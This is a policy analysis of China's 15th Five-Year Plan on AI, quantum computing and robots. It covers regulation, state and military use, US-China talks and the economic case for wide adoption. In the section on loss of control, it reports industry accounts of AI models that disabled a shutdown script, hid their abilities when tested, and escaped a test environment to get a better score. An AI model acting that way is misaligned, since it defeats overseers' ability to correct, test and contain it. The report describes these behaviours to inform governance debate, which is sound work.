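American companies are also ahead in other designs. Quantinuum announced in November 2025 that it had made 48 error-corrected logical qubits from 98 electrically charged atoms. IBM plans to build a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029.

Box 8 calls for "fault-tolerant universal quantum computers" and "scalable specialized quantum computers". China is stronger in specialised machines, which handle one type of problem and can often tolerate more errors. The Hefei university's Jiuzhang machines, the first of which dates from 2020, have used particles of light to beat the best supercomputers at a calculation that has had little practical use.

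The box sets no target for the number of qubits and no deadline other than the end of the plan. Yin Hejun, the science minister, named quantum technology and controlled fusion among the government's research priorities in autumn 2026, according to *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (2026). Central funds are supposed to encourage local governments and companies to spend more of their own money, which may work better for robots than for quantum computers, which have hardly any customers.

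### Whether the plan aims for global leadership

Foreign reports often describe the plan as a bid to lead the world in these fields. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) links the phrase "extraordinary measures" to leadership in AI and quantum technology. In the plan, that phrase applies to six other fields, such as chips and machine tools, and China is trying to catch up in most of them.

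The plan does state a general aim to lead. Its objectives for 2030 include "securing a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", and the part on science calls for "a dominant position of technological development". The first aim is modest, since drawing level counts. The Party's 2025 recommendations expressed the same idea as *bingpao lingpao* (并跑领跑), which means running alongside or out in front. The plan doesn't list the fields or explain how to judge who is leading.

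Boxes 3 and 8 set no target for China's world ranking in humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces or quantum computing. The State Council's 2017 plan was bolder, aiming to make China the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025, the industry ministry and six other bodies also called for two or three globally influential brain-computer interface companies by 2030.

MIT FutureTech quotes Meicen Sun, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, as saying that five years ago Chinese policymakers were mainly worried about falling behind, and that they now see "a real chance we can be a true leader". They have some grounds for this view. By the plan's loose standard, officials could already claim that China leads in making humanoid robots, although most of those robots have not yet done useful work.

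## Safety rules and the state's own use of AI

Chapter 14 of the plan deals with AI regulation in one dense passage. The government commits to improving AI laws, algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment, to managing risks throughout an AI system's life, and to acting against deepfakes. Most of these tools already existed when the NPC approved the plan. Regulators enforce binding rules on the AI services that the public uses, chiefly to control content, but they have so far issued only guidance on AI that might escape human control.

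China has no general AI law, though experts had written drafts of one by October 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Scholars at Nanjing University want a short law of principles that leaves the details to later regulations (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). For now, companies must follow many narrower rules. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, plus provisions on recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar media.

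| Provision in Chapter 14 | Main rule or document by December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | Provisions on recommendation algorithms (2022) and generative AI (2023) | Binding |
| Security assessment | Generative AI measures (2023) and a national standard (2025) | Measures binding; standard formally voluntary |
| Transparency and deepfakes | Deep synthesis provisions (2023) and labelling measures (2025) | Binding |
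| Risk management over a system's whole life | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Incident-reporting rules and AI response guidelines (both 2025) | Reporting binding; guidelines not |
| Liability of developers, operators and users | Supreme People's Court opinion (2026) | Guides judges |
| Rights in AI-generated works | Rulings in individual cases | No general rule |

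### Registration, assessment and labels

Before a company can legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Registration therefore works much like a licence. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

A technical document from February 2024, the basis for the 2025 national standard, lists 31 risks to test for. Eight are political, such as undermining state power or national unity, and the others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it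 should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every political subject.

Since September 2025 companies have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and hidden markers in the files. In late 2025 the CAC's Shanghai branch ran special enforcement campaigns on generative AI companies, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC penalised ByteDance's video editor Jianying and image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Regulators are evidently willing to act against large companies, but it is much less clear how many deepfakes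 they catch, since a fraudster can crop out a label or use a foreign tool.

Regulators have responded to new AI products with new rules. In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on digital avatars, which would require clear labels and protect people's rights to their likeness, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. That month the CAC and four other agencies also issued rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. The final companion rules are less strict than their draft in most respects but stricter on protecting children.

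### Emergencies and liability

Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* describes a trend towards more proactive regulation. The reporting rules cover hacked AI services but were not written for misbehaving AI agents. Voluntary guidelines from September 2025 deal specifically with AI emergencies.

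The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the law contains the first provisions on AI safety in a Chinese statute.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability in cases involving deepfakes, voice cloning and AI errors (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). Providers of AI software are liable for harm only if they were at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a drug, the patient has to show that the provider was careless, for example by ignoring known errors. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe users more care as a system becomes more autonomous. The standard is stricter for robots, so a patient injured by a care robot should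 have an easier case.

The Hangzhou Internet Court had already used the fault test in a case where a chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus. The chatbot then generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong. The court held that a chatbot cannot make promises on a company's behalf and rejected the user's claim.

It is hard to prove who is at fault when nobody knows why a model produced an answer. Box 8 of the plan, on frontier research, includes work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Better methods would help engineers find defects and might help courts decide who caused them. The box gives no budget or goal for this research.

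### Safety, security and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English translations of Chapter 14 switch between the two, so readers may mistake the drafters' single subject for two.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the best guide to what officials include in "AI safety". TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drew it up under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The risks it lists include false answers, biased data, stolen personal information, robots that injure people, and export controls that cut off chips and software. The 2025 version discussed falling demand for traditional labour, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. A Chinese promise to strengthen "AI safety" can therefore refer to censorship, hacking, unemployment or American sanctions.

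Chapter 14 does not mention loss of control over advanced AI, but TC260's framework covers it in some detail. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to get a better score. The framework's preface describes early signs of AI improving itself and calls for vigilance about whether people can still predict and control its development. One of its five principles is to keep AI "always under human control".

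The framework also adds detail to the plan's phrase about managing risk over a system's whole life. It has separate guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, and it grades risks by a system's purpose, intelligence and scale. An agent that controls part of a power grid would need more checks than one that books restaurants. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Developers must show that 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers are acceptable, but no comparable rule requires them to test for deception or resistance to shutdown.

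Officials seem to be taking the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China. By September 2026 the CAC itself was flagging loss of control, along with biological risks, Concordia AI reported. The prevailing view is still that AI is powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had opened the subject for discussion but had not yet decided its position.

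The models may be changing faster than the rules. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold.

### Sandboxes, triggers and crackdowns

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina forum that law supports Chinese innovation more than outsiders assume. She bases this on the sandbox and trigger-based approaches in Chapter 5 of the plan.

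Sandbox regulation suits products that cannot start without the state's help. Traffic law assumes that a car has a driver, so driverless taxis could not leave the laboratory unless officials acted. Chinese regulators opened limited trial zones, then worked out rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. By March 2026 robotaxis had reached more than 20 Chinese cities. TC260's framework recommends sandboxes for AI more generally, so that developers can make mistakes while the risks are small.

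Under trigger-based regulation, in Zhang's account, officials often step in only when a problem has become widespread and politically awkward. She credits this tolerance with much of the early growth of China's internet companies and thinks officials now treat generative AI similarly.

Zhang partly accepts the objection that late intervention tends to be abrupt. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, destroying most of a large industry within months. Companies had grown for years without knowing where the limits were, and by the time officials acted, they wanted to look tough. Under AI Plus the damage could spread further, because a hospital or factory that had rebuilt its work around AI agents might lose them with little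 warning.

Zhang's account fits some risks better than others. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The first big Chinese chatbots opened to the public at the end of August, two weeks after the final rules took effect. Regulators therefore did not wait for a trigger before acting on political content. They have been more willing to wait on AI agents, which is riskier because an agent may cause serious harm before anyone can respond.

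*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) provides some evidence on how often Chinese AI policy changes direction. The researchers trained a language model to compare pairs of government directives and applied it to AI policy from 1980 to 2024. For the years under Xi, they found 1,147 cases in which a later directive broadened an earlier one, 86 in which it narrowed one and 18 in which it reversed one, so reversals made up about 1.4% of the changes. Changes of any kind were much more common between national directives (9.7% of pairs) than provincial ones (1.6%), so companies have most reason to watch the central government.

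These figures are only mildly reassuring. "Broadening" includes making a rule stricter, so a crackdown could count as one of the 1,147. Officials can also crack down without issuing a new directive, by enforcing an existing rule more strictly.

### Government offices, police and the military

The state is also a major user of AI. Chapter 13 of the plan commits it to introducing large language models in government offices in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner" and to providing services that identify what people need before they ask. In February 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, began using 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's model for tasks such as checking documents. Each had a human supervisor. National guidelines issued that October treat large language models as aids to staff and prohibit officials from entering state secrets into ordinary models.

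Using AI to draft documents is fairly harmless because officials can correct a bad paragraph, but using it to decide whom they investigate is more dangerous. Box 10 of the plan extends AI to market supervision, public security and "cyberspace governance", which in practice includes controlling what people say online. Mei Danowski of the consultancy Natto Thoughts points out in the DigiChina forum that campaigns against online misinformation and abuse also remove other content regulators dislike.

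In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by police in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. It found that the app was linked to a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones. The system flagged people for investigation for behaviour as ordinary as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. It did not need very advanced AI, and with current models fewer officers could search far more messages and camera footage.

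The plan devotes much less space to military use. Its part on defence does not contain the ordinary Chinese term for AI, though military documents usually use the term "intelligentised" warfare instead. The Party's October 2025 recommendations are more direct and call for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and of defences against them. Civilian programmes also help the military, since better chips and steadier robots have military uses.

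### Regulating its own programme

The same government therefore promotes, uses and regulates AI. The industry ministry has a campaign to put humanoid robots to work, and its vice minister Xin Guobin said in August 2026 that several cities were being organised to carry out AI ethics reviews, according to Xinhua. TC260's safety framework describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority".

Combining the roles of AI regulator and user has advantages. Officials who use AI every day learn where it fails, and a ministry that buys AI systems can insist on safe ones without waiting for a new law. A government that relies on AI also has its own reasons to want it to be reliable.

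The safety rules are weakest when the state itself causes the harm. The registration rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a system that only the police use. Facial recognition rules require organisations with large collections of face data to register, but they allow cameras in public places when public security requires them, and the police largely decide when that is. A company that breaks the personal information law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. If a government body breaks the same law, its superiors order it to correct the problem and may discipline the officials responsible.

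China also lacks outsiders who could force a correction. Courts answer to the Party, and the CAC is a Party body as well as a state one. A citizen whom a police algorithm wrongly flags has little chance of learning why. A newspaper that investigated the case would risk trouble from the regulator that is supposed to prevent such abuses. More accurate AI would reduce mistaken flags, but it would also help officials find the critics they are looking for.

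### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved quickly on its main international promise in the plan, to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, four months after the vote on the plan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

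Xinhua names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as founding members. The attraction for poorer countries is probably access to technology and training. In Chapter 14, China promises to help developing countries build AI capacity, and in Box 10 it encourages them to write regulations, technical standards and ethical guidelines with China. If those standards suit Chinese models and equipment, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell in those countries.

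An organisation without the United States could still be useful for training officials or sharing test methods, but it could do little about the most advanced AI, because American companies develop much of it. The agreement's published aims are too general to show whether members will have any obligations. The organisation's first budget and work programme should be more informative than the number of signatures.

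### Talks with the United States

China and the United States reopened direct talks on AI in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing. Their agreement promised to end a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). American documents call the subject "super intelligence", a term that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's account emphasised preventing "misuse and abuse" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

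The incident channel could be the more valuable of the two. If an AI agent running in one country broke into a bank in the other without anyone ordering it to, the victim's government might take this for a deliberate attack. A quick call could allow time for an investigation, though it would not prove that the attack was unintended. That depends on officials being willing to admit that they have lost control of a system, which neither government would find easy.

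Neither China nor the United States agreed to slow down. Lee notes that China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slower pace as "fearmongering", and that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Both governments think they have more to gain from moving quickly, and China also suspects that a slowdown would preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement, as Bessent described it, is much broader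 than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

However, "involved" could mean very little. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved in the decision, but the software has effectively made it. Neither government could easily check how the other's commanders use their systems, so the promise will depend mostly on each military's wish to keep control.

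## The case for putting application first, compared with the United States and South Korea

Chinese officials defend AI Plus mainly as a way to keep the economy growing while the workforce shrinks. Their argument rests on four claims:

- Most of the economic gain from AI comes from using it widely.
- China's factories and data make wide use easier there than in most countries.
- The government can speed it up.
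- Higher productivity will make up for an ageing population.

The evidence is strongest for the value of wide use and weakest for the hope that AI will offset ageing.

### Why wide use matters

Economists often estimate what a technology adds to total output by multiplying the share of the economy that uses it by the percentage it cuts from costs there. By this method, an AI system that cuts costs by 40% in industries making up 3% of the economy adds about 1.2% to output, while a cruder system that cuts costs by 10% across 30% of the economy adds 3%. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument from history, that great powers pulled ahead less by inventing general technologies such as electricity than by spreading them through their economies.

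Participants in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop also concluded that AI's economic effects depend on how fast and widely it spreads, as well as on how good the best models are. According to the IMF summary, electricity supply and work that must be done in person limit growth, even if models improve quickly.

Wide use doesn't guarantee a gain, though. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025. Companies that used AI more heavily did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. These companies can buy the best models in the world, so access to good models is evidently not enough. But the result is an equal problem for AI Plus, because heavy use gave no clear advantage either.

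### Two studies of Chinese firms

*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) examines whether AI raises productivity more in some technical fields than in others, using data on Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022. It measures a field's readiness for AI by how often its patents also involve AI, and a company's AI capability by its public statements, hiring and assets.

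AI raised productivity more in ready fields, but the difference was small. Among companies with the same AI capability, revenue per employee was 3% of a standard deviation higher in the most ready fields than in the least ready. That would move a company in the middle of a ranking of 100 up about one place. Investing in AI appeared to do harm in fields that weren't ready.

The researchers then tried to isolate cause and effect by using 1,343 local AI policies, which pushed some companies to invest in AI for reasons unrelated to their own performance. The estimated effects became 10 to 20 times larger, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the true effect is bigger than their first estimates. But provinces with many AI policies may also have helped the same companies in other ways. The policies did not predict productivity at companies without AI, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule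 it out.

The data also end just as ChatGPT appeared. A company can use a chatbot without years of preparation in its field, so readiness may matter less now.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides newer and stronger evidence from one company. Between September 2023 and June 2024, an online retailer that sells manufacturers' goods to consumers in more than 100 countries tested generative AI in seven parts of its business. The researchers don't name the company, but several of them work in Zhejiang, so it is probably Chinese. The company randomly assigned customers, or in one case products, to a version with AI or to its usual service.

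| Use of AI | Usual service | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | No live help | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting search terms and writing product descriptions | Older software or human work | Sales up 2–3% |
| Advertising | Mostly human work | No detectable change in sales |
| Disputing refund claims made through banks | Mostly human work | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live chats | Mostly human work | Reported satisfaction up 5.2% |

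The successful uses were worth about $5 per customer a year, and customers did not return more goods or give lower ratings. The biggest gain came where the retailer had previously offered no help, so human staff might have raised sales too. Managers also chose the uses they thought most promising, and one of the researchers worked for the company. Some of the extra sales may have replaced sales at other shops, which would make the gain to the whole economy smaller.

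Still, the retailer expanded from seven uses to more than 60 by 2025, which suggests it found them worthwhile. But an online shop has good data and can test a change on millions of people within weeks, advantages a chemical plant lacks. Zeng and colleagues advise companies in unready fields to wait until the technology suits them, which is hard to reconcile with the State Council's goal of 70% penetration by 2027.

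### China's factories and data

China has an unusually large and varied manufacturing sector, so a developer who gets an AI system to work in one factory has many similar factories to sell it to. Consumers are already used to paying and shopping by phone. Some industrial fields have also become much more ready for AI. By Zeng and colleagues' measure, machine-tool parts rose from the second-lowest tenth of technical fields in 2016 to the top tenth in 2022.

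The companies that are supposed to go first are less well prepared. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* cites a 2022 survey in which only 4.5% of executives at state-owned enterprises thought their digital upgrades were meeting expectations, and 60% said their companies were at an early stage. Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at developing technology than at spreading it. One reason he gives is that China trains excellent AI specialists at its top universities but has weak institutions for training ordinary engineers.

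Most of the gain from AI may come from outside factories. Chinese officials told the IMF that they expected higher adoption in services, according to its yearly review of the economy, the *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). China restricts trade in services more than most of the countries the review compares it with. The IMF recommends opening service industries to more competition, which would give an insurer or a hospital group a stronger reason to adopt AI than a penetration target does.

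### How much the government can do

Local policies seem to get companies to invest in AI. In Zeng and colleagues' data, companies' AI capability rose after their provinces issued AI policies. But the capability measure includes what companies write about their strategy, and a company may mention AI more often simply because officials like to hear about it.

Policy can also get companies to invest without ensuring that they invest well. The IMF puts the cost of China's industrial policy at about 4% of GDP a year, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 10/2026* (2026), a Bank of Finland newsletter. The IMF also estimates that steering money to the wrong places has lowered GDP by 2%. With GDP at 140 trillion yuan, that is about 5.6 trillion yuan a year in support and about 2.8 trillion in lost output.

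Some measures work against fast adoption. Charles Sun of Yale notes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price preference for domestic products in government purchasing. Officials would treat a Chinese system costing 110 yuan as if it cost 88, so it would beat an equally good foreign one costing 100. This would help Chinese suppliers but leave the purchasing agency with less money for other AI projects. Sun also asks what will happen if the technologies that Chinese subsidies favour turn out to be technically unsound.

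The government is probably most useful for work that no single company has a reason to do, such as setting standards, sharing data and training engineers. Ding thinks small and medium-sized firms adopt technology quickly only when market forces drive them. A mayor can pay for a pilot project at a furniture maker, but it's much harder to make the project profitable for the firm.

### Whether AI can make up for ageing

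About 22% of Chinese people are over 60, and Trivium China cites a forecast of 32.5% by 2035. *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China* (Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg, 2026) uses an economic model to project that ageing alone could slow annual growth by about 2 percentage points between 2024 and 2050. China's recent increase in the retirement age offsets only 0.2 points of that.

The plan aims to double the 2020 level of GDP per person by 2035. Given growth since 2020, total GDP would have to grow by a little over 4% a year for ten years. The IMF expects growth to fall from 4.5% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2030. To stay on course in 2030, China would need roughly three-quarters of a percentage point more growth than the IMF expects, from AI or another source.

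One published estimate of AI's contribution looks fairly close to this. In Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* (2026), Lu Zhe, chief economist at Soochow Securities, puts it at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year. But his figure includes investment in AI and exports of AI-related products. A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody uses it. Exports of AI-related products rose by 37% in the first four months of 2026 and accounted for 44% of China's export growth. China is gaining a good deal from selling AI equipment, but these sales show little about whether AI makes Chinese workers more productive.

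South Korea is a discouraging example, because automation hasn't solved the problem of slow growth in an ageing population there. It had the world's highest density of industrial robots in 2023, with about one for every ten factory workers, and its population is ageing even faster than China's. Its economy grew by only about 1% in 2025. Growth might have been even lower without the robots, and AI can do many jobs that older robots can't.

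Ageing may also cause shortages in jobs that AI is less suited to. Chatbots and agents are best at office work, while an older country needs more nurses and carers. Box 10 of the plan calls for robots in sectors that lack workers, but robots that could care for an elderly person are much further from ready than software that could replace a junior accountant.

### Weak household demand

Higher productivity raises output only if somebody buys the extra goods. In the plan, the government calls the gap between strong supply and weak demand "acute". Household consumption in China is about 20 percentage points of GDP below the world average, while investment is about 20 points above it, according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026). Garcia-Macia (2026), in *How China’s Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth*, blames the long property slump and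 a weak social safety net for making people reluctant to spend.

Suppose AI lets a washing-machine factory make 10% more machines with the same staff. If Chinese families don't buy more, the factory can export the extra machines, cut its prices or lay off workers. China already had a record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025, and consumer prices did not rise that year. Layoffs would weaken demand further.

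AI could also move income away from the people most likely to spend it. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models how AI might spread through Asian economies. In the model, national income shifts from wages towards owners of capital, which helps older households with assets more than young workers. The model isn't specific to China, but a shift like this would make it harder for China to rely on its own consumers.

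Defenders of AI Plus can answer that cheaper goods leave families with more to spend, and that new products create new demand. The government included AI devices in its 2026 subsidies for consumer goods. But such subsidies mostly bring purchases forward, since a family that buys an AI phone this year won't need one next year. The IMF thinks that more social spending and easier access to city services for migrants could raise consumption by up to 3% of GDP. The government's first steps were small. In March 2026 it raised the minimum monthly pension by 20 yuan, about $3.

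This objection is a reason to add other policies to AI Plus, but not necessarily to scale it back. China will need higher productivity as its workforce shrinks, however much its households spend. But without stronger domestic demand, much of the gain could end up as lower prices and more exports.

### Jobs

Official unemployment figures show no AI shock so far. The urban rate averaged 5.2% in the first five months of 2026, against a target of around 5.5%, according to China Daily (2026). But about 320 million people have flexible work such as gig jobs. A dismissed clerk who starts delivering meals still counts as employed, so AI could reduce people's incomes substantially before the unemployment rate rose.

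Job advertisements are an earlier warning sign. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 752.6 million advertisements posted on five Chinese recruitment sites between January 2022 and June 2026. They split the text into tasks and scored each task by how much of it a language model could take over. Occupations made up mostly of tasks that a model could largely take over lost a growing share of advertisements.

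Tasks declined more slowly than occupations. The link between exposure to AI and lost share was about 1.6 times as strong for occupations as for broad types of task. For example, a company might stop advertising for a bookkeeper and expect its office manager to keep the accounts. Within the occupations that companies still advertised, the mix of tasks hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues do not attribute this to AI, because an economic slowdown could produce the same pattern. The property slump, for example, has hurt many office-based businesses. Job advertisements also measure hiring, not job losses. But if AI is part of the cause, young people looking for their first office job will be affected before older workers.

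The government has started to prepare for job losses while still expecting AI to create jobs. In June 2026 the State Council published an employment plan for 2026 to 2030 that calls for research into a system to monitor AI's effect on work, with early warnings for jobs at risk. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority* points out that none of this exists yet. The employment plan also has no target for new urban jobs, whereas the previous one required more than 55 million, according to Caixin Global (2026).

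Shujing He of the consultancy Plenum said in the Gulf Times article *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that adopting AI seemed to be a higher priority than preventing job losses. That is risky because AI could replace graduates in the late 2020s, before ageing causes the worst of the labour shortage in the 2030s and 2040s.

### Whether a lead in the best models matters more

A country that spreads ordinary models widely could still fall behind one with much better models. Automating some work has no value until a system can do all of it. A bank cannot leave an agent to handle loan applications alone if it gets one decision in 20 wrong, however cheap the agent is. Better models could also make adoption easier by cleaning up a factory's data and writing the software that connects its machines, two of the jobs that hold Chinese manufacturers back.

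A lead could also widen, because as AI does more of the work of AI research, a laboratory with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner. In cyber warfare, even a few months' advantage might allow serious harm. If these effects are large, China's effort to put today's models into every factory could look like a damaging distraction.

The main reply is that leads in AI have not lasted long. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and companies everywhere can copy published methods. If the United States developed a useful model eight months before China, but American companies took four years to adopt it and Chinese companies took two, China would finish adopting it 16 months earlier.

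That calculation assumes that Chinese companies adopt AI much faster than American ones, which Ding doubts, and that the gap between the models stays at eight months. If the American lead grew to three years, China would finish a year after the United States. The case for application first is strongest if models improve at a similar pace in both countries and physical limits such as electricity and machinery slow everyone down. It is weakest if AI soon speeds up its own development, because companies that waited for a better model could still overtake those that started early.

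China's chip shortage limits the wide use of AI as well as the training of new models, so application is not an easy substitute for developing frontier models.

### The plan's line on general AI

Chapter 12 of the plan includes a commitment to explore "pathways towards general AI", at the end of a sentence about encouraging innovation in AI agents, embodied AI and other technologies. The 2025 Opinions don't mention the subject. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the phrase the first explicit reference in a major national policy document to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In April 2023, however, the Party's Political Bureau had already called for attention to developing general AI.

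Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks the Chinese government considers AGI worth researching but has deliberately not staked the country's future on it. She points out that the premier's 2026 work report didn't mention AGI, and concludes that officials see it as a longer-term goal that shouldn't distract from today's AI. In the United States, by contrast, AI companies' predictions drive much of the debate. Costigan cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that something equivalent to AGI could arrive within one or two years.

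Costigan also argues that the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI" and describes what a system is for, while American definitions emphasise human-like intelligence. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* makes a similar point and traces the term to plans from 2017.

The translation is weak evidence of what officials want. Chinese researchers use the same term for AGI in the American sense, as in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute that studies how to build human-like minds. The phrase's position in the plan and the cautious verb used with it are better evidence, and they support Costigan's reading. Officials would also be unlikely to hint at AGI in the plan if it were a secret priority.

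She slightly overstates her case by treating the phrase as the plan's only approach to AGI. Box 8, on frontier research, also calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", and Chapter 12 commits the government to studying very large computing clusters, which companies need mostly to train the largest models. The plan leaves the government room to pursue AGI seriously later. It probably also helps researchers who already want to pursue AGI, because they can cite a national plan when they apply for funding.

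### The United States

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa argues that it has a lot in common with the Chinese plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to international competition and want to speed up its development and use. Both also support open models despite the safety risks. The American plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", while the Chinese one uses military phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions".

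The biggest difference, in his view, is the role of the state. The American plan tries to help companies mainly by removing rules, while the Chinese plan gives the government a much larger part in providing chips, computing networks and data. American funding comes mostly from private investors. For example, when OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, they planned to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, nearly all of it private.

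The American plan also identifies slow adoption in large, established organisations, such as those in healthcare, as a bottleneck. It calls for test centres and a "try-first" culture, which closely resemble China's pilot bases and its rules on tolerating failed trials. American officials want wide use too, but they rely more on companies to achieve it and set no national target.

The federal government has since intervened more than the plan suggests. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In November it launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools and access to government data and supercomputers, much like "AI+ science and technology" in China. An article in Study Times, the journal of the Party's main school for officials, cited the Genesis Mission and American chip subsidies to argue that China's "extraordinary measures" were normal.

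The US government has been more willing to intervene in AI over perceived threats to national security than over perceived risks to consumers. The United States still has no general federal AI law, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. But in 2026 the government briefly restricted overseas access to one of Anthropic's models and tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

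### South Korea

South Korea combines parts of both approaches. Its government wants to make it one of the world's top three AI powers. The country also shares many of China's reasons for applying AI in industry: a large manufacturing sector, an ageing population and heavy dependence on exports. In September 2025 the industry ministry set up an alliance of about 1,000 companies and institutions to bring AI into factories.

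South Korea is also funding its own models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build them with public support, including chips and data, and planned to drop the weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it cut Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The government wants South Korea to be able to build a model without foreign parts, even when a free Chinese part works well, so its aims go beyond application.

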